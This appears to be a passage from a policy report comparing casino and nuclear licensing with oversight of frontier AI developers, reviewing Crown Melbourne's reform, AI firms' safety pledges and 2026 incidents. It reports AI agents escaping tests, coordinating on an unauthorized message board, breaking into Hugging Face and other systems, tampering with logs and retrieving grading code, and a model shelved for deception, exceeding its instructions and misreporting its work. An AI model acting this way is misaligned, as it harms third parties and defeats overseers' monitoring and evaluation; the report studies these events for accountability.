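Disobeying an order would be an offense, and Crown would pay the costs. Access to privileged material was especially useful because Crown had used privilege to keep evidence from the regulator.

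The government gave the job to Stephen O'Bryan, a barrister and former anti-corruption commissioner, from January 2022. Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution* reported that he could veto board decisions, which the government called an "unprecedented step in Australian corporate oversight".

Victoria also shifted the risk of inconclusive evidence onto Crown. After O'Bryan's final report, the regulator had about three months to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable. If the regulator was not, or if it missed the deadline, Crown would lose the license. Crown had used delay against the regulator for years, and it now risked losing the casino if it did so again.

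### Suitable again

By 2024 Crown had a new owner and new leaders. Finkelstein had recommended a law to make Packer's company reduce its stake from 37 per cent to less than 5. Packer sold the whole stake when Blackstone, an American investment firm, bought Crown Resorts in 2022. Finkelstein had recommended keeping the license largely because he trusted the directors then leading the reforms, but they also left, and other people finished the work.

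The state raised the maximum fine to $100 million, and the regulator fined Crown about $250 million in five cases, all for conduct before 2022. Two of the cases concerned failures to protect gamblers, and the others concerned the payments through the hotel, unpaid taxes and misuse of checks. GGRAsia reported that the fine for the hotel payments was $80 million and that the failures to protect gamblers had lasted about 12 years.

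Most of these fines came after Blackstone took over. Blackstone had presumably allowed for them in its price, but Packer still received about $3.3 billion for his shares. The British court had warned about a similar outcome, and the FCC had once tried to prevent such outcomes by refusing to let broadcasters accused of wrongdoing sell their stations.

In March 2024 the VGCCC announced that it was clearly satisfied that Crown was suitable. Its main evidence was O'Bryan's four reports, which came to nearly 4,000 pages. He had found no sign, since his appointment, of the kind of serious and systemic misconduct the inquiries had exposed. Crown's board was more independent, and its controls against financial crime were much stronger. But he wrote that Crown would need time to demonstrate "embedded culture change throughout the organisation". The New South Wales regulator found Crown suitable to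 run the Sydney casino the following month.

The Victorian evidence about Crown's systems is good, but the evidence about its character is weaker. The regulator described Crown as probably the most closely scrutinized casino in the world, and it gave the company O'Bryan's first three reports so that it would know what still needed fixing. That was a sensible way to get the problems fixed. But Bergin had quoted a definition of culture as "what people do when no-one is watching", and there was not yet any evidence of how the new Crown behaved without such close scrutiny.

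The VGCCC also treated Crown's plan for three more years of reform as a sign that Crown would stay suitable. This is hard to reconcile with Finkelstein's view that promised improvements do not make a company suitable now. The VGCCC answered that complete transformation was a much higher standard than suitability. It said it would order Crown to carry out the plan and scheduled another review for 2027.

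### Was Crown too important to close?

Some critics thought Victoria had been too lenient. In 2021, Business News Australia's *Royal Commission deems Crown Melbourne too big to fail* described the decision that way. Rees's *Royal Commission "didn't go hard" enough on Crown* quoted a former Melbourne city councillor who thought the state should have "curtailed more aggressively" what Crown could do.

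Events in Sydney support the critics. New South Wales was dealing with the same parent company and much of the same misconduct, but Crown's casino there had not opened. The state could therefore keep gamblers out without closing an existing business, and it did so until August 2022. The Melbourne casino was already running and stayed open. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two states have separate laws and Bergin left the choice of penalty to the regulator. It still suggests that Crown was safer from closure in Melbourne because so many people already depended on the casino there.

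On the other hand, Victoria got most of what it could have gained by cancelling Crown's license. Crown got a new owner and board, paid large fines and accepted much tighter control, and its employees kept their jobs. A new licensee would probably have taken over the same building and many of the same staff. If Finkelstein was right that the problem lay in Crown's systems and habits, cancellation would not have solved it either.

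Star Entertainment, Crown's rival in Sydney, had also dealt with Suncity, one of the junkets that Bergin criticized Crown for using. In 2022 Adam Bell, the barrister who had questioned Crown's executives at her inquiry, found Star unsuitable too, partly because it had disguised gambling payments as hotel charges. The New South Wales regulator suspended Star's license and fined it $100 million, but appointed a manager who kept the casino open. In 2024 a second inquiry by Bell found that Star was still unsuitable, but the casino again stayed open. Unlike Crown, Star had no wealthy new owner to pay for its reforms, and by early 2025 it was close to running out of money and needed a rescue led by the American casino company Bally's.

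The threat to cancel Crown's license was weak in 2021 partly because nobody had prepared to carry it out. Finkelstein noted that Xavier Connor, who advised Victoria on casinos in 1983, had doubted that cancellation would be as effective as it seemed, because it would probably damage jobs and tourism. Yet in 2022 the VGCCC discovered that Crown, unlike other major gambling licensees, had never had to produce a workable plan for handing over its business. The regulator spent the next two years on a contingency plan it called "Plan B". Parliament strengthened the powers of a replacement manager, Crown's owners agreed to keep providing shared services after a cancellation, and a commercial adviser was ready to take over the casino.

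By 2024, the regulator could have taken away Crown's license and kept the casino open. It never had to, so nobody knows how well the plan would have worked. But a regulator needs such a plan before it can credibly threaten to revoke the license of any operator the public relies on. The same would be true of a frontier AI developer whose models run inside thousands of other businesses.

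## AI developers' published safety commitments, kept, broken and revised

The regulators who judged Three Mile Island, RKO and Crown could work from inspection reports, sworn testimony and the companies' own past filings. Frontier AI developers have never needed an operating license, so no agency has a file like that on them. The nearest substitute is the public promises they have made since 2023 and what outsiders have learned about whether they kept them. Several groups have tried to turn this patchy record into scores, but the scores mostly measure what a company publishes, and a few individual cases are more informative.

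### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to share information about risks with each other and governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find faults, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on each model's abilities and limits, and research on risks to society.

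The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. But Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody created a way to monitor whether they did.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, none of which had made the White House pledges. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

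Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents contain the companies' most specific promises, but a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

### Three attempts to keep score

Wang and colleagues turned the White House pledges into yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the text of the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced technology, had seven outside experts give each company letter grades for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

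| | What they scored | Companies | Criteria | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House pledges, to the end of 2024 | 16 | 30 yes-or-no questions | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of safety frameworks | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
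| Future of Life Institute | Practices, disclosure and policy positions, to June 3, 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators | Anthropic highest with a C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

The White House study measures disclosure, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no adequate public document from the company itself, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same security score as a company with no security.

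This matters most for the worst result in the study, an average of 17 per cent for protecting model weights, because companies have a fair reason not to describe their defenses in detail. The figure is also uncertain, since the study's own table of results gives an average of 23 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 100 per cent in the table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. On either figure, most companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers. Each security question was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

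Other scores are probably too high. The average for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half of the companies got credit even though they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company did something else that undercut them. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers before discussing the rest. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, where two people guessing would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording.

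The companies' own accounts are also hard to rely on. OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress about three months after signing, and Anthropic has a web page that matches each promise to what it has done. But Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the claims they checked. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a reward program for reporting security flaws without specifying that the program covered its AI systems.

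Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. They calculated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This is a useful answer to companies that call stronger promises impractical, since a competitor has already made each of them. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

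Their study can't establish whether any company follows its framework, as they acknowledge, so a company could score well by writing an excellent policy and ignoring it. They took their criteria from earlier work by a group that included one of them, so the low scores partly reflect that group's view of good risk management. Their criticism of the frameworks' language is harder to dispute. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and nobody can later prove that a company broke a promise only to consider a pause.

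The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring performance, because it includes safety test results and each company's record on incidents. But it also grades disclosure and political positions, such as whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so a regulator couldn't tell how much of Anthropic's C+ came from the safety of its models and how much from its disclosures.

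Anthropic came first in two of these exercises and second in the other, but in February 2026 it dropped the industry's best-known safety promise. A regulator would learn more from a list of individual promises that recorded what each company said it would do, when it was due, what happened and how the company explained itself. Nobody has compiled such a list for the whole industry. The best-documented cases suggest that it would need five categories: promises that were too vague to test, kept late, broken, openly revised before they applied, or kept even though this hurt the company.

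### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20 per cent.

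After US senators asked about its safety work that summer, OpenAI said the 20 per cent had always been for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. That is a broader purpose than the one it had announced, since safety work across a company can include tasks such as filtering abusive requests, which have little to do with controlling a superintelligent system.

Many critics call this a broken promise, and on the most natural reading it probably was one. But that would be very hard to prove, because OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how it would count the share, or how much it would provide each year, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The promised amount also became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units when it made the announcement, it had promised 20. If it had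 1,000 units three years later, it could keep the whole promise with 2 per cent of them.

The case is better evidence of how OpenAI makes promises than of whether it keeps them. The 20 per cent figure made the pledge sound exact, but nobody outside the company could check it. A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could find out what the team asked for and what it got. It could also ask executives what they meant by the figure in 2023 and compare their answer with what they told the senators in 2024. An inaccurate account of the past could itself count against the company, as in the FCC's Reading Broadcasting case.

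### A late report and a missed deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, and within days made it available to the public for free. Google published a short report about three weeks later, which critics complained contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. It published more afterwards.

Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. General availability came in June, so by that standard the report was early. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them.

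The White House pledge required reports on significant new public releases but set no deadline, so Google can fairly say that it kept the promise. The report was still late, because people who used the model in the three weeks before it came out had no report to read. The risks to someone who can open an app and use the model are the same whether or not Google calls it "experimental", though the word may describe how Google saw it.

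OpenAI used a similar argument the following month. When it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a spokesperson said that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.1, which was mainly an improvement for programmers, but in both cases the company that made the promise also decided whether it applied. A regulator could remove most of that discretion by tying the report to an event it can observe, such as the model's first release to the public.

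xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less of an excuse. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, it published a draft framework. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it governed nothing the company was actually building. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without a new version or a public explanation. In July xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, and in August it finally published the framework.

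Although xAI eventually published the framework, it had broken a promise, if a fairly small one. It had chosen the date itself, missed it by more than three months, and in the meantime released a major model, the kind of decision the framework was meant to guide. Its silence made this worse, and publication didn't fully fix the problem. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using evidence gathered up to June 2026, gave xAI an F overall, and according to the index, no procedure connected a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to its release decisions.

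Bergin said the New South Wales regulator could consider Crown's forgotten promise before accepting new ones. A regulator could sensibly treat xAI's missed deadline the same way. The missed deadline is weak evidence that the company's models are dangerous, but it is a good reason to want the next framework itself before a release, rather than a promise to write one.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

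Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Other companies copied parts of the idea, and many people regarded the pause as the strongest promise any developer had made. Anthropic's employees encouraged this view, and repeatedly told at least one outside critic that the policy was a commitment they wanted the public to hold them to.

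Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on the company's position relative to its competitors. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports on its models, with outside review of some reports.

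In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument for giving up the pause was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also believed that some of the strictest safeguards were impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

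The argument about competitors is plausible, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic already knew it had rivals. Anthropic benefited from the promise in the meantime, including by gaining a reputation for caution that helped it recruit staff and influence lawmakers, and it didn't have to give up those benefits when it changed the policy.

Even so, Anthropic did not break a promise in the sense that xAI did. It had never announced reaching the point where the old policy required a pause, and it changed the policy in public, under a new version number, and gave its reasons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the new version, which he thought replaced firm limits with arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic. But he also wrote that officially breaking commitments showed more integrity than "silently breaking them later".

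The timing of a revision should count for a lot, because a promise is worthless if a company may escape it by announcing a change the day before it would have to act. An earlier revision came closer to such a last-minute change. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders against whom its stricter security standard had to protect its model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change was public and may have been a reasonable correction to a rule that was too broad, but it took effect just when the original rule would have been inconvenient.

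A regulator would therefore want to know how close the company was to the point where the old promise applied, and what its staff thought about that at the time. Outsiders can rarely tell. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and noted that a sensible adjustment was hard to tell from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic does publish a list of its policy's versions, but there are many. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

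According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If every company's promise depends on what the others do, one careless company can free all of them from their promises.

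### The release OpenAI gave up

Most of the promises in the record, such as publishing a report or joining an industry forum, were easy for a large company to keep, so keeping them reveals little about what the company would do under pressure. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of that.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

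*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults are particularly serious in a model designed to work unsupervised.

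The decision followed several public statements. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter requirements. It restarted one of the larger runs on August 28. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI also described a new alignment evaluation that could block a model before the company's own staff used it.

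OpenAI gave something up by keeping its word. Both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios noted that Anthropic had declined to slow down only days before the August pause. A company that cared only about appearances could have released GPT-6.1 Astra and listed its known faults in the system card, which most customers would probably never have read.

But OpenAI gave up less by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra than the headlines suggested, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a strong product. It was also under intense scrutiny after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. In the Three Mile Island case, Commissioner Asselstine doubted reforms that the operator had made only when its license was at risk, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI set the standard itself and judged whether the model met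 it, without committing in advance to a published score. Outsiders can't tell whether the company's own rules required it to give up the release, or whether it would make the same decision about a model that narrowly passed.

This is still the best evidence in the record that a frontier developer will act on a safety test when it would rather not. The evidence would be stronger if a regulator could see the test results, including those for models OpenAI did release.

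### The incentive to promise less

A regulator that counts broken promises could end up rewarding companies for making few. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has no published safety framework and so has never broken one. Anthropic has published many versions of its policy, which has given critics plenty to find fault with. This difference is not evidence that DeepSeek has the better record.

The proportion of promises a company keeps doesn't show how much it has done for safety. Suppose one company promises ten safety measures and carries out eight, while another promises two easy ones and carries out both. The second company has the higher rate, 100 per cent against 80, but has carried out only a quarter as many measures.

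If the regulator instead writes its own list of what every developer should do, and the list consists of those ten measures, the first company scores eight and the second scores two. Stelling and colleagues already grade the wording of frameworks this way, giving a company no credit on a criterion that its framework doesn't address. A regulator could do the same for conduct, and companies would then no longer benefit from staying silent about a measure.

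Promises that go beyond the common list pose the harder problem. Companies know more than regulators about what is possible, so some of the most useful promises will be ones nobody required. If a company risks its license whenever it fails to keep an ambitious promise, its lawyers will tell it not to make any. Signs of such caution have appeared now that California and the European Union have begun to make parts of these frameworks binding. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new laws, while its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go further. This separation makes it easier to keep the more ambitious promises out of the documents that regulators will enforce, though it may be only a convenient way to organize the paperwork.

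For these extra promises, the regulator should care less about whether a developer changed its mind than about how it did so. A developer that tries something difficult, finds that it doesn't work and promptly says so has given the regulator useful information, and should lose little by this if it still does everything on the common list. If it abandons a promise in practice but keeps it on its website, outsiders will go on relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. The regulator would then have reason to doubt what else the developer tells it, however generous the original promise was.

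## OpenAI and Anthropic: candor about incidents and risks

The way a company reports bad news is good evidence of its candor. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and each disclosed that its agents had got out of a test and broken into other organizations' computers. An official deciding whether to license the two companies could ask each one what it knew, when it told anyone, what it left out, who noticed, and what it changed.

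The official would also have to track how well established each answer is. A company may have admitted a fact, an outsider may have found it, or someone may only have alleged it. By early December 2026, no court or agency had ruled on any of the matters below, so an official who insisted on adjudicated misconduct, as the FCC usually does, would have very little to consider.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

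On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, testified in 2025 that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on material from another executive for the memo.

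The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The lawyers also concluded that concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors had not caused the dismissal.

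The breakdown in trust that the summary describes could have happened either because Altman misled the directors or because they misjudged him. OpenAI did not publish a finding on whether he had been candid, so the board's charge remains an allegation, though one made by the people he reported to. A licensing official could ask for the full review and for the safety information the directors had received.

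### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many employees were worth more than everything else they owned.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back former employees' shares. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and removed the provision from its exit paperwork.

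OpenAI has admitted to the agreements, but what Altman knew about them is still disputed. He may have signed the documents without reading them closely, which would make him careless rather than dishonest. But in the South Texas case, the nuclear commissioners held that a company could lose its license for "abdication of knowledge" alone.

The agreements would matter to a regulator even if OpenAI never enforced them. At Three Mile Island, much of the case about the leak tests depended on a former operator who was willing to talk. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged employees from going to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

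### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental agents could hack, and many of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

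OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month. It said it was working with Hugging Face on a forensic investigation and would add stronger safeguards to future training and tests, according to City & State PA (2026). With this statement and the August pause in some of its training, OpenAI showed fairly quickly what it would change. It did much worse at noticing the attack, because the victim found out first even though OpenAI was running the agents.

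The best independent evidence about the agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarized their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Some also tried to tamper with logs, which is troubling because an investigator would normally start with them.

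OpenAI could redact the investigators' report before publication. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise, according to the copy of their opening statement posted by beSpacific (2026). The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of OpenAI's candor, because the investigators studied the models' behavior, not what the managers knew. OpenAI had also defined which dates counted as part of the incident.

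The choice of dates matters because an incident occurred outside them. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in November, on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general began to demand answers from OpenAI in August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Alabama accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" before receiving any documents. It also belonged to a coalition of states that accused OpenAI of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena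 at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

On November 16 California sued. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties, as Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, explained. The state makes its case in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Four of its allegations bear directly on candor:

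- OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies.
- In the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.
- It told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.
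- It answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

California also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

The words "ignored or missed" cover two different failings. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, the company was bad at monitoring its agents, which is a failure of competence. If they saw the signs and the company kept telling the public its tests were secure, it may have lied. Internal messages from June and early July could show which happened. METR's investigation can't, because most of those weeks came before the period it focused on.

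The figure of 80 needs similar care. It probably counts something real, since California attributes it to OpenAI, but a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on a hospital. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which groups the worst case with all the others. Nobody can tell how many were serious without a description of each incident. If California is right that OpenAI has those descriptions and won't provide them, OpenAI is responsible for much of the uncertainty.

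OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information.

Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. But escapes by other companies' agents do not explain what OpenAI gave California. Only the correspondence between OpenAI and the state would show who is right about that, and the court may eventually see it.

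OpenAI's legal position also differs from RKO's, because RKO was applying for licenses and had to volunteer what the FCC needed, while OpenAI had not applied to California for anything. A company that expects a lawsuit may contest a subpoena, and its lawyers will usually tell it to hand over as little as the law allows. A licensing official should therefore hesitate to treat a narrow response as proof of bad character. The official could ask for the same records as part of an application and treat a refusal much more seriously.

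### Anthropic's agents and its August risk report

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted something similar to the Hugging Face break-in, saying that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Bonta's complaint is against OpenAI alone, so Anthropic has not had to answer comparable allegations in court about what its staff saw beforehand. A licensing official should ask Anthropic for the same kind of internal messages as those requested from OpenAI, because the lack of a lawsuit does not show that Anthropic's staff noticed the problem any sooner.

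Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next version of Claude. If this makes AI progress much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic's safety framework therefore has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company discusses the danger in its published risk reports.

In its first such report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research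 substantially before automating all of it.

That review criticized Anthropic's reasoning but did not accuse it of hiding anything. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that much of the evidence was private, including internal tests and the full survey, but that Anthropic had summarized it and had already shared some of it with METR.

Anthropic published its second report on August 14. The company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its models now did so well on its best tests of research ability that the tests were no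 longer informative.

In the same report, Anthropic also admitted that its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses of a model, had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. The discovery led it to raise its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger, picked this out of the report's 186 pages. An outsider would have had great difficulty finding the gap.

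### How fast was the research going?

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

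Anthropic's statement in August ("not yet twice as fast") and METR's figure ("about twice as fast") could both be right. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to improve by one unit a month and now improve by two, and that AI's help accounts for 0.6 of the extra unit. Without that help they would improve by 1.4 units, so AI has made progress about 1.4 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4), even though the pace has doubled.

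This doesn't clear Anthropic, because METR reviewed the August report itself and still concluded that it understated what was happening. METR had warned the company in May about acceleration short of full automation, so Anthropic should have been looking for it. On the public evidence, Anthropic misjudged what was happening and an outsider found the error. An official would need to know what Anthropic's researchers were telling its executives in July and early August before calling it a lack of candor.

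Some of that evidence exists, but the public can't read it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same, but the redactions also suit a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not give the same assurance about the November assessment.

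Still, METR saw the evidence and could tell readers it was missing, whereas Crown had kept its privileged records from the regulator itself. An AI regulator could avoid most of this difficulty by reading the redacted material in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it from other developers would not justify withholding it from the government.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if the speed-up is observed or expected, and Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

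Anthropic made this substantial change publicly, in under three months. But the wording let the company say it had crossed the threshold without conceding that the August report was wrong about the models it already had. The announcement could also have helped Anthropic as well as hurt it, since investors may well be pleased to hear that a company's progress is speeding up. An official would want to know when Anthropic's expectations changed, and whether anyone there had argued in August that it had already met the threshold.

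### The European inquiries

The European Commission is asking both companies about the agents that escaped. Its inquiries were still at an early stage on December 6, 2026. The Commission had sent requests for information in October, and a spokesperson said it was "currently assessing" the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

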